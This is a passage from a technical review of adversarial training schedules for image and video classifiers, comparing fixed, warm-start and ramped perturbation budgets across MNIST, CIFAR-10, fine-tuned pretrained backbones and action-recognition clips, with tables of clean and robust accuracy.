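Fixed training at 16/255 did not fail here, and it had the best robust accuracy of the three at 16/255. The warm start had 7.1 points more clean accuracy but 3.7 points less robust accuracy. The case for using a warm start to rescue failed training therefore rests mainly on the MNIST results.

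Addepalli and colleagues have another explanation for the low clean accuracy at 16/255. Attacks on a robust model tend to change features that people also use, and at this budget they can alter what the picture shows. In one example, a perturbed image of a frog looks partly like a deer but is still labeled "frog" in training. They find that many attacks at 32/255 change the label a person would give. A warm start can't fix this, because some of the training inputs then have the wrong label.

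High-contrast images kept their apparent class at budgets where low-contrast images lost it. Addepalli and colleagues put the limit for imperceptible changes at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with many low-contrast images. Dark or hazy footage might need a lower budget for the same reason, although they didn't test video.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the training method. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an unaltered image and on its attacked version. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the fixed training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1% with TRADES but rose from 15.8% to 26.7% with standard adversarial training. One likely reason is that TRADES chooses its perturbations by maximising the difference in outputs.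 In a separate test of their own method, Addepalli and colleagues found that this produced weaker attacks than maximising the classification loss.

### A false success at 0.5

A run whose loss falls at a very large budget may have learned to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. For example, Shaeiri and colleagues used a warm start to train an MNIST model at 0.5, and it appeared to have 80% robust accuracy under the training attack. That accuracy can't have been genuine, because a perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

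They then attacked the model again with 1,000 smaller steps of 0.01, and its accuracy fell to 30%. With 2,000 steps that followed the actual gradient instead of only its sign, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. Training had made the model's gradients misleading for the original attack, an effect known as gradient masking.

Many of the usual checks didn't reveal this. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when they restarted the original attack from ten random points or ran it for 2,000 steps at its old step size. Neither 100 million random perturbations per image nor attacks transferred from other models worked. A smaller step size, and then a different update rule, exposed the problem.

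Training with a finer attack of 200 steps of 0.005 also removed much of the apparent success. The final training loss was 1.2 instead of 0.6, and robust accuracy under that finer attack fell from 80% to 30%. Shaeiri and colleagues believe that with an accurate enough attack, training at 0.5 would fail completely, as it should.

The model with a budget of 0.4 withstood all the same PGD attacks. But Liu and colleagues found that their own 0.4 models were most vulnerable to Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. It cut the robust accuracy of their fixed-budget model to 80.4%, compared with 84.8% under the strongest gradient-based attack. This is a sign of some gradient masking, so the 90% reported for the warm start may also be too high. Shaeiri and colleagues tried a different gradient-free attack, which failed against their model, but they note that the attack needed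 more tuning.

### Raising the budget gradually

A gradual ramp raises the budget in many small steps instead of the warm start's single jump. Shaeiri and colleagues started from a budget of zero on MNIST and added 0.01 per epoch, reaching 0.4 after 40 epochs. The final model had 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at 0.4, one point more than with the warm start. The same doubt about gradient masking applies to this result.

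One suggestion is to stop the ramp when the training loss suddenly jumps. A single run then gives a rough estimate of the largest workable budget, but it can't replace a proper sweep because the model trains for only one epoch at each budget.

The ramp did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where models trained with several linear and exponential schedules either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. The paper gives no figures for these runs, so it isn't clear how close any of them came to working. Nafez and colleagues later tested the idea on surveillance video.

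Liu and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10, though at a target of only 8/255, where fixed training already works. They compared a fixed budget with a linear ramp from zero and a cosine ramp, which rises slowly at first and then faster:

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(e) = \varepsilon_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi e}{D}\right)(\varepsilon_{\max} - \varepsilon_{\min})$$

Here e is the epoch and D is the length of the schedule. Both schedules rise to the target budget and then hold it. On CIFAR-10, ε_min was 0 and ε_max was 16/255, so both reached the target of 8/255 at epoch D/2.

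They also tested a periodic version, which reset the learning rate and the budget to their starting values after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. They saved a model at the end of each of the three periods and combined the models' predictions. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. Each cell lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under whichever of their five attacks lowered it most.

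| Network and target budget | Fixed budget | Cosine ramp | Linear ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 98.4% / 80.4% | 98.9% / 83.2% | 98.9% / 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.8% / 41.4% | 74.9% / 41.1% | 76.4% / 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.4% / 42.7% | 81.6% / 43.8% | 81.5% / 44.3% |
| VGG, three periods combined | 71.7% / 43.4% | 76.1% / 44.2% | 78.1% / 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, three periods combined | 79.0% / 49.0% | 80.1% / 49.5% | 79.7% / 49.3% |

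The effect of the linear ramp depended on the network. With VGG, an older convolutional design, it added almost five points of clean accuracy but hardly changed robustness. With ResNet-18, it added 1.6 points of robust accuracy and left clean accuracy about the same. The much larger robust gain in the last row came mostly from the resets and the combined predictions, since the fixed-budget version already reached 49.0% and the two ramps added less than half a point.

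Ramping the budget helped most clearly where training with a fixed budget was unreliable. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 with different learning rates. Both ramps worked over a wider range of rates than the fixed budget did, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Ramping up the learning rate over the first ten epochs instead, with the budget fixed, did worse than the budget ramp at a final rate of 0.0001, and some runs failed to converge at 0.0003 and 0.001. Shaeiri and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 in their main MNIST experiments, which is consistent with the learning rate having caused their failures.

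Network size also mattered. When Liu and colleagues shrank LeNet to an eighth or a quarter of its usual width, training at a fixed budget of 0.4 failed to converge. Both ramps still produced competitive models, so the small networks could learn robustness that fixed training didn't produce. If the same pattern holds for video, there is more reason to try a ramp with a compact model than with a large one.

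### Isolating the ramp at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues use a ramp as part of a larger method. At epoch e of a run with E epochs, the training budget is

$$\varepsilon(e) = \max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}{4},\; \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\cdot\frac{e}{E}\right)$$

With a target of 16/255, the perturbation budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises linearly, reaching 16/255 in the last epoch. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve at the same time, so the model faces the largest attacks when its weight updates are smallest.

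Once the budget passes 12/255, the full method also changes the training objective. It alternates between searching for perturbations that keep the image perceptually similar and letting the network's answer shift partly towards its prediction on a more heavily attacked image. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 80.2% clean accuracy, with 51.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 22.7% at 16/255. These figures alone don't isolate the ramp's contribution.

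The supplement includes two runs without those changes to the objective, one with the ramp and one with a fixed budget of 16/255. The robust figures are again for GAMA-PGD.

| Dataset and training budget | Clean | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ramp to 16/255 | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed 16/255 | 51.0% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
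| CIFAR-100, ramp to 16/255 | 57.8% | 25.9% | 11.3% |

This is the strongest evidence here that a ramp can help at a large budget. The ramp raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy at 8/255 by almost three points on both. At the target budget, robust accuracy fell by one point on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Three runs of the complete method on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations below 0.2 points, so the clean-accuracy gains probably aren't due to chance.

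The comparison lacks a run of the same method at a fixed budget of about 8.5/255, which is the ramp's average over the whole run and roughly half the fixed run's budget. A lower average budget would be expected to raise clean accuracy even if increasing the budget in stages had no benefit, and this control would help separate the two explanations. The standard method at a fixed 10/255 had 79.4% clean accuracy but only 18.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 24.9% for the ramp. The lower average therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

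The initial period at a quarter of the target budget made little difference. When Addepalli and colleagues removed it from the complete method and raised the budget from the start, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.6 points at 8/255 and 0.2 points at 16/255. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

### A near-null result at 8/255

At smaller budgets, a ramp may have little to improve. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) compared a fixed budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a linear ramp that reached 8/255 after 60 epochs, running each version with three random seeds. Only 4,000 training images had true labels, and a separately trained model labeled the rest.

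The ramp raised clean accuracy from 82.65% to 83.28%. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, robust accuracy was 50.68% with the fixed budget and 50.66% with the ramp. Under PGD with 20 steps, it rose from 55.94% to 56.29%, so testing only with PGD would have shown a small robustness gain that did not appear under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

Ye and colleagues also raised the budget to 10/255 by epoch 70 before returning it to 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.85%, only 0.17 points above the fixed-budget result, which had a standard deviation of 0.13 points across seeds. Clean accuracy was 82.54%, slightly below the fixed-budget figure.

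## Fine-tuning a pretrained model at a large budget

Most of the failures described so far were in models trained from random weights. Video models usually start from weights pretrained on a large dataset without adversarial examples, and then continue training on the target task. Experiments on photographs show that pretrained models can still fail, although starting with useful features should make them less likely to get stuck with an output that ignores the input.

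Ngnawé and colleagues studied the problem with six pretrained image networks, or backbones. Two vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50) came from ordinary supervised training. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, which trains a network to match images with captions.

They gave each backbone a new, randomly initialized classification layer and trained all the weights for 50 epochs. The five datasets covered aircraft variants (100 classes), car models (196), bird species (200), dog breeds (120) and everyday objects from Caltech256 (257). The training attack was seven steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracies from these experiments were measured with ten steps of APGD, except where AutoAttack is named.

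### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues call it suboptimal transfer when fixed-budget fine-tuning gives much lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone. They set no numerical cut-off, so the term covers anything from a noticeable loss to a useless model.

When Swin and ViT were fine-tuned at budgets from 1/255 to 9/255, clean accuracy fell by as much as 14% at 1/255 and by at least 10% at 4/255. The dataset mattered more than the backbone. At 4/255, Swin reached 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech256 but only 7.7% on the aircraft dataset, whose classes look much more alike.

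The dog dataset was easier than the bird dataset at budgets below 4/255, but about as hard or harder above that. A pilot run at a small budget may therefore be misleading about which dataset will be harder at a large one.

### The delay before learning starts

Validation accuracy rises from the first epoch in ordinary fine-tuning, but it can stay near chance for many epochs in adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed budget. Ngnawé and colleagues measure this delay as the first epoch in which clean validation accuracy exceeds 5%. Chance is 1% or less on all five of their datasets.

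The delay grew with the budget. At 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Some runs never passed 5% in 50 epochs.

The correlation between longer delays and lower final accuracy was above 0.9. A late start could lower accuracy by leaving fewer epochs for learning, but a hard task could also cause both the delay and the lower accuracy. A much longer fixed-budget run would help separate the two explanations. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

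When Swin was trained on the cars at a fixed budget of 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss was almost equal to it. This suggests that the network's output barely depended on its input during the delay, as in the failures from random weights. The pretrained features evidently did not prevent this.

### A schedule with two turning points

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, is the three-stage schedule mentioned in the first section. For a target budget ε_g, the training budget at epoch t is

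$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

The ramp begins at epoch T₁ and reaches the target budget at epoch T₂. The number of epochs between them determines how steep the ramp is. After T₂, the model trains at the full budget.

Ngnawé and colleagues chose T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 from the worst case, Swin on the aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning there reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay with a fixed budget was about 37 epochs. They then used the same values everywhere. With epochs numbered from 0 to 49, the schedule looks like this:

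| Epoch | Share of target | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 20% | 0.8/255 | 1.6/255 |
| 22 | 40% | 1.6/255 | 3.2/255 |
| 27 | 60% | 2.4/255 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 80% | 3.2/255 | 6.4/255 |
| 37–49 | 100% | 4/255 | 8/255 |

The first epochs need no attack. With PGD-10, skipping it for about a quarter of training saves over a fifth of the computation.

### Results at 4/255 and 8/255

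Ngnawé and colleagues score each model on clean accuracy, robust accuracy and expected robustness, the average over test budgets introduced earlier:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon$$

They estimate the integral by measuring accuracy at every whole-number budget, averaging each pair of neighbouring results, and then taking the mean of those averages. If accuracy is 80%, 75%, 65%, 50% and 40% at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 (out of 255), the four averages are 77.5%, 70%, 57.5% and 45%, and expected robustness is their mean, 62.5%.

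Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the target and expected robustness, in percent. The backbone rows average over the five datasets, and the dataset rows average over the six backbones.

| Average for | Fixed 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3 / 16.9 / 26.5 | 71.0 / 22.7 / 46.4 | 15.6 / 5.8 / 10.1 | 63.9 / 11.6 / 34.4 |
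| Swin | 56.4 / 32.1 / 44.4 | 79.8 / 39.5 / 60.9 | 35.6 / 14.2 / 24.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 / 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1 / 37.6 / 49.9 | 84.1 / 45.7 / 66.6 | 19.8 / 9.6 / 14.3 | 79.0 / 28.1 / 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 / 26.6 | 67.8 / 20.1 / 42.7 | 22.9 / 8.8 / 15.1 | 55.6 / 10.5 / 29.8 |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 / 8.9 | 73.8 / 39.1 / 57.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 / 5.6 | 68.6 / 24.9 / 46.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 / 18.9 | 80.7 / 49.1 / 65.9 | 14.0 / 7.4 / 10.5 | 76.4 / 32.2 / 54.9 |
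| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 / 4.7 | 69.2 / 29.8 / 49.7 | 2.6 / 1.8 / 2.1 | 64.8 / 20.5 / 41.3 |
| Caltech256 | 65.4 / 43.0 / 54.3 | 81.0 / 48.9 / 65.7 | 50.4 / 25.7 / 37.5 | 75.5 / 33.6 / 54.5 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 / 20.0 | 82.4 / 45.3 / 65.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 / 3.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 / 54.2 |
| Birds | 47.2 / 23.6 / 35.1 | 77.4 / 34.6 / 56.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 / 11.4 | 70.2 / 17.4 / 42.3 |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 / 32.0 | 70.8 / 21.5 / 45.6 | 20.0 / 5.7 / 12.0 | 59.0 / 8.6 / 30.1 |

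The gains are far larger than those from ramping the budget when training from random weights. The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at both budgets. The two CLIP backbones gained the most. At 4/255, they were the worst of the six backbones with a fixed budget, but with the schedule the CLIP ConvNeXt had the best robust accuracy.

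The schedule did not always improve robust accuracy at the target budget. The fixed budget did better in 9 of 30 combinations at 4/255 and in 3 of 30 at 8/255 (2 in the paper's text, but 3 in its table). These exceptions were mostly on dogs and Caltech256, where fixed-budget training had worked reasonably well. For example, ResNet-50 on Caltech256 at 4/255 had 40.0% robust accuracy with the fixed budget and 34.7% with the schedule. A ramp can therefore reduce robustness when fixed-budget training already works reasonably well.

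Expected robustness can rise even when robust accuracy at the target budget falls, because it gives weak attacks as much weight as strong ones. On dogs at 8/255, the schedule raised Swin's expected robustness from 26.7% to 31.1%, while its robust accuracy at the target fell from 11.1% to 8.7%. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the average suits settings where perturbation size varies randomly. Accuracy at the target is the relevant figure against an attacker who always uses the full budget.

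There is good evidence that the schedule does more than make training easier on average, a question the earlier CIFAR-10 ramps also raised. Its average budget over the run is about half its target, so the schedule to 8/255 averages about 4/255. Yet it gave higher clean accuracy than a fixed 4/255 in 28 of the 30 combinations. On the aircraft, Swin reached 69.2% with the schedule and 7.7% with the fixed budget.

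Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing each epoch's budget uniformly at random between zero and the target. This has the same average as the schedule but puts some large budgets early in training, and the order clearly matters. With a target of 8/255, Swin reached only 7.8% clean accuracy on the aircraft and 53.7% on the cars, compared with 69.2% and 78.0% under the schedule.

For the schedule, Ngnawé and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on Swin for the aircraft and the cars, and the results were similar to those from APGD. The largest drop was 1.2 points, from 43.2% to 42.0% on the cars at 4/255. This makes gradient masking unlikely in those models, but the check doesn't cover the other backbones or the datasets where fixed-budget training did well.

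The choice of learning rate may weaken the comparison. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned it for the fixed budget and reused it for the schedule, which should favour the fixed budget. But they limited each search to 30 minutes, while a full run took between 15 minutes and an hour. A short search may have missed learning rates that would have worked later in training, so better tuning might have prevented some of the fixed-budget failures.

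### When to start and finish the ramp

Ngnawé and colleagues tested how much the two turning points matter by varying them for Swin on the cars. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the target budget.

| T₁ | T₂ | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 / 44.7 | 63.3 / 21.8 |
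| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 / 24.8 | 81.0 / 12.1 |

For the fixed budget of 8/255, the paper's main results give 13.2% clean accuracy instead of 6.5%. Either figure is a failure.

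When the budget jumped to its full value at epoch 12, validation accuracy fell back to its starting level and never recovered, even though the model had already learned the task from unaltered images. Good clean accuracy is evidently not enough preparation for a large budget. The successful warm starts in the previous section also involved a jump, but they began with a model that was already robust to smaller attacks.

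Ending the ramp at epoch 30 instead of the default 37 raised robust accuracy by about 4 points at 4/255 and 3 points at 8/255, with little change in clean accuracy. Stretching the ramp to the end of training reduced robustness much more than ending it at epoch 37 did, because the model hardly trained at its target budget. Anyone who cares mainly about robustness should therefore train at the full budget for a good part of the run.

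An automatic version of the schedule shows the same effect. It starts the ramp when validation accuracy stops improving (less than a 2% change, with a patience of five epochs) and raises the budget until training ends. For ConvNeXt on the cars at 8/255, it reached 29.9% robust accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the default schedule. Clean accuracy was about 86% with both.

### If the backbone is already robust

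The result is different when the backbone was adversarially pretrained. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ConvNeXt on the aircraft dataset at a fixed 8/255, it reached 74.7% clean and 48.0% robust accuracy. The schedule raised clean accuracy to 78.0% but cut robust accuracy to 36.5% and also lowered expected robustness. Long ordinary fine-tuning probably erases some of the backbone's existing robustness.

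With the schedule, the ordinary ConvNeXt reached 75.0% clean accuracy on the same task, about the same as the robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget, but its robust accuracy was only 28.8%. So the schedule closed the gap between ordinary and robust backbones in clean accuracy but not in robustness.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a broad comparison of fine-tuning methods, found a smaller advantage for robust pretraining. Among large models fine-tuned for only five epochs, the top two used ordinary backbones and the third used a robust one. The ranking uses combined scores, so even the top models may have lost a lot of accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

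### Budget warm-up for vision transformers

Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how to combine them, with fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) increased the budget linearly at the start of training because their transformer struggled in the first few epochs of adversarial training. Their main experiments started from random weights.

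Without a warm-up, a small transformer called XCiT-N12 reached 48.5% clean accuracy and 30.5% robust accuracy against APGD on 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255. A 5-epoch warm-up raised these to 52.0% and 32.9%, and a 20-epoch warm-up raised them to 56.1% and 34.9%. A 30-epoch warm-up brought no further gain.

On the full ImageNet, with a larger XCiT, the benefit almost disappeared. A 10-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.7% to 29.4%. Removing the heavy data augmentation then added 9.4 points of robust accuracy, and a larger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) added 3.0. Debenedetti and colleagues added the warm-up first, so the comparison doesn't show how much the warm-up contributes when augmentation is light.

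The warm-up also did not prevent every collapse. A ConvNeXt trained with heavy augmentation failed with and without the warm-up, but trained well with light augmentation and a larger weight decay. Another network, PoolFormer, collapsed with the larger weight decay and worked with the smaller one. Augmentation and weight decay are therefore worth checking before blaming the budget for a failed run.

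They also fine-tuned robust transformers at 8/255, starting from models pretrained at the same budget. On Caltech-101, a smaller relative of Caltech256, the XCiT reached 87.6% clean and 61.7% robust accuracy after 20 epochs. Its clean accuracy was only 2.8 points below the 90.4% from ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone. Fine-tuning at 8/255 is therefore manageable when the backbone has been pretrained at that budget.

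How much a budget warm-up helps may depend more on whether the model starts from ordinary pretrained weights than on the type of network. Earlier work found little benefit in ResNets, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that warm-ups mainly help models with few built-in assumptions. But Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule raised ResNet-50's average clean accuracy by 30 points at 4/255, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

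The later paper *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) instead starts with a large budget and lowers it linearly, because large perturbations sped up early convergence but hurt performance later. Lowering the budget helped only occasionally, and the goal was better general performance rather than resistance to attack, so the result doesn't directly contradict ramping the budget up.

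### Budgets for vision-language models

Many recent systems reuse CLIP's image network, and some video models build on CLIP too. The budgets in recent work on adversarial fine-tuning of these models range from 2/255 to 8/255:

- *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trains LLaVA, which answers questions about images, at 4/255 with three attack steps. By default, the attack is used only in the second stage of training, when the model learns to follow instructions.
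- *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP at 4/255 and 8/255 and tests each model at its own training budget. The average robust accuracy of TeCoA, an earlier fine-tuning method, falls as the budget rises. Since both budgets change together, this could be due to worse training, a stronger test attack or both.
- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tests fine-tuned CLIP models at 2/255 and 4/255, and treats both as high.
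- *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses 8/255 as an extra, stronger test, under which the original LLaVA fails almost completely.

A budget of 8/255 is therefore at the high end for these models. None of these four results tests whether a ramp would make a larger training budget workable.

Two papers deal with early damage to pretrained features in other ways. *LORE* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning quickly moves a network's internal representations of unaltered images away from their pretrained values, especially early in training. It adds a constraint that keeps the representations close to those values, which stabilises training even at high budgets. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training a CLIP-style model adversarially from the start on web-scale data. It reports about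 20% better robustness on ImageNet than the previous best models, but few video teams could afford to repeat this.

### Applying the schedule to video

All the evidence for the schedule comes from images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent video experiment in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, training video networks at 8/255 for 40 epochs. Standard PGD training lowered a Video Swin Transformer's clean accuracy from 59.9% to 40.2% on UCF-101 and from 49.6% to 18.5% on HMDB-51. This drop resembles suboptimal transfer, but the network may have started from random weights, since 59.9% is low for a pretrained model on UCF-101.

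The collapse of the pretrained X-CLIP anomaly detector on surveillance video is a closer match, although its task and loss are different. In either case, checking for the delay requires only the clean validation accuracy at each epoch. A long flat stretch at the start would be a reason to try the schedule.

The result could be different on video. A video model built on an image backbone often has new layers for combining frames, which start from random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may take longer to train these layers, in which case T₁ would need to be later. Video input is also larger, and no experiment shows whether it needs a slower ramp.

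For a first attempt, the turning points can be scaled to the length of the run. T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 30 out of 50 epochs become roughly 5 and 12 in a 20-epoch run. The ramp then takes 7 epochs instead of 18, so the budget rises more than twice as fast per epoch. If clean accuracy drops sharply during the ramp, the obvious next step is a longer run with a gentler rise.

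## Choosing a budget for short action clips

Kinfu and Vidal ran the most detailed of the few studies that vary the training budget on short action clips. Like Ngnawé and colleagues, they started from a pretrained network. They used a 3D ResNeXt-101, whose convolutional filters span time as well as height and width, pretrained on Kinetics-700, a dataset of more than 650,000 videos in 700 categories. After ordinary fine-tuning on UCF-101, the network reached 92.3% clean accuracy.

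They compared fixed budgets with a rising budget, a falling budget and a random mixture, but looked for the best step size first.

### Finding the step size

Kinfu and Vidal attacked the ordinary fine-tuned network with many combinations of step size and number of steps. The loss peaked at a step size of about 1/255 for a budget of 4/255, and at about 1.8/255 for a budget of 8/255. The peaks were narrow. Smaller steps made the attack very weak, and larger steps also weakened it. The loss was flat for step sizes of at least twice the budget, where every step ends at the edge of the allowed range.

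They repeated the search for budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and fitted a line to the best step sizes:

$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 0.2\,(\varepsilon + 1)$$

The step size and the budget ε are both in units of 1/255. The best step is 1 at a budget of 4, 1.8 at 8 and 2.6 at 12, so it is close to a quarter of the budget over this range. The line through these points shouldn't be extended to very small budgets, because at ε = 0.25 it would make the step as large as the budget.

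After ten epochs of adversarial training at 8/255, the same step size still gave the strongest attack, and a wider range of step sizes than before worked about as well. A run with a fixed budget can therefore keep the same step size throughout.

### Training with the strongest attack

Kinfu and Vidal trained at a budget of 8/255 with three step sizes: the best step size, half of it, and a step equal to the budget. They also trained at 4/255 and 12/255 with the step equal to the budget. In the table, every test attack uses the best step size for its budget. Budgets and steps are in units of 1/255, and accuracies are in percent.

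| Training budget | Training step | Clean | Tested at 4 | Tested at 8 | Tested at 12 | Tested at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 (half the best) | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 (the best) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

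The strongest training attack produced the worst model at 8/255. Changing only the step size shifted clean accuracy by 44 points, more than the difference between training at 4/255 and at 12/255. When papers use different step sizes, differences in their results may therefore come from the step size rather than the budget.

Kinfu and Vidal conclude that training with optimal attacks gives a weak defence. But this run may have failed in the same way as the run at 12/255, whose clean accuracy was similarly low. A stronger attack at the same budget makes early training harder, much as a larger budget does. A lower learning rate or a ramp might have prevented the failure, but Kinfu and Vidal tried neither at this step size.

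The run with half the best step size may not have used its full 8/255 budget. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of PGD steps, but five steps of 0.9/255, starting from zero perturbation, would reach only 4.5/255. The run's results differ by less than 1 point from those for training at 4/255, at test budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. If the attack took ten steps, it could have reached the full budget, and the similarity would need another explanation.

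An attack with a step equal to the budget can reach the edge of the allowed range, but its search is coarse. With a budget of 8/255 and a start at zero, it can only change each value by −8, 0 or 8 (out of 255). This makes it weaker than the best attack, but it still exposes the network to full-size changes. Training with this step size gave the best robust accuracy of the three at every test budget from 8/255 up.

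### Fixed budgets of 4, 8 and 12

The three runs with the step equal to the budget are the fairest comparison of budgets. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Raising it from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 30 points and also reduced robust accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255. For this network and dataset, the workable limit for fixed-budget training evidently lies between 8/255 and 12/255.

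The paper's table gives little support for the abstract's claim that a smaller training budget makes a model more robust at test time. At a test budget of 8/255, training at 8/255 gave 23.3% and training at 4/255 gave 19.9%. At a test budget of 4/255, training at the matching budget was ahead by 0.6 points, and at 15/255 the model with the largest training budget did best.

A smaller training budget did better only at 12/255, where training at 8/255 gave 13.6% and training at 12/255 gave 13.5%. With 3,783 test videos, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of videos alone, so the two are tied. The 3.4-point difference at 8/255 is too large to come from the choice of test videos, although a second training run might have changed it.

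Kinfu and Vidal's discussion of the table matches its numbers more closely than the abstract does. They recommend training at the test budget when that budget is known, with a step size other than the best one. The sweep does show that a large training budget can fail to improve robustness even against attacks of the same size.

### Raising the budget from 0 to 12

When the test budget isn't known in advance, Kinfu and Vidal suggest varying the training budget. They tried three ways of varying it between 0 and 12/255, again with the step size equal to the budget.

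| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 4 | Tested at 8 | Tested at 12 | Tested at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Fixed 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Rising, 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Random mixture, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Falling, 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The rising budget gave 27 points more clean accuracy than a fixed budget of 12/255, and 7.5 points more robust accuracy when tested at 12/255. Compared with a fixed budget of 8/255, it gave 3 points less clean accuracy but more robust accuracy at every test budget. This is the best evidence for ramping up the budget on video, though Nafez and colleagues found no benefit from doing so on surveillance footage.

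The gain is closer to the one Ngnawé and colleagues found with pretrained networks than to the gains from the CIFAR-10 ramps, which did little to improve robust accuracy at the target budget.

A lower average budget is unlikely to explain the result. If the budget rose evenly, its average was 6/255. Kinfu and Vidal didn't train at a fixed 6/255, but training at fixed budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 reached 12.8% and 13.6% at a test budget of 12/255. A fixed 6/255 would have to do far better than both to match the ramp's 21.0%.

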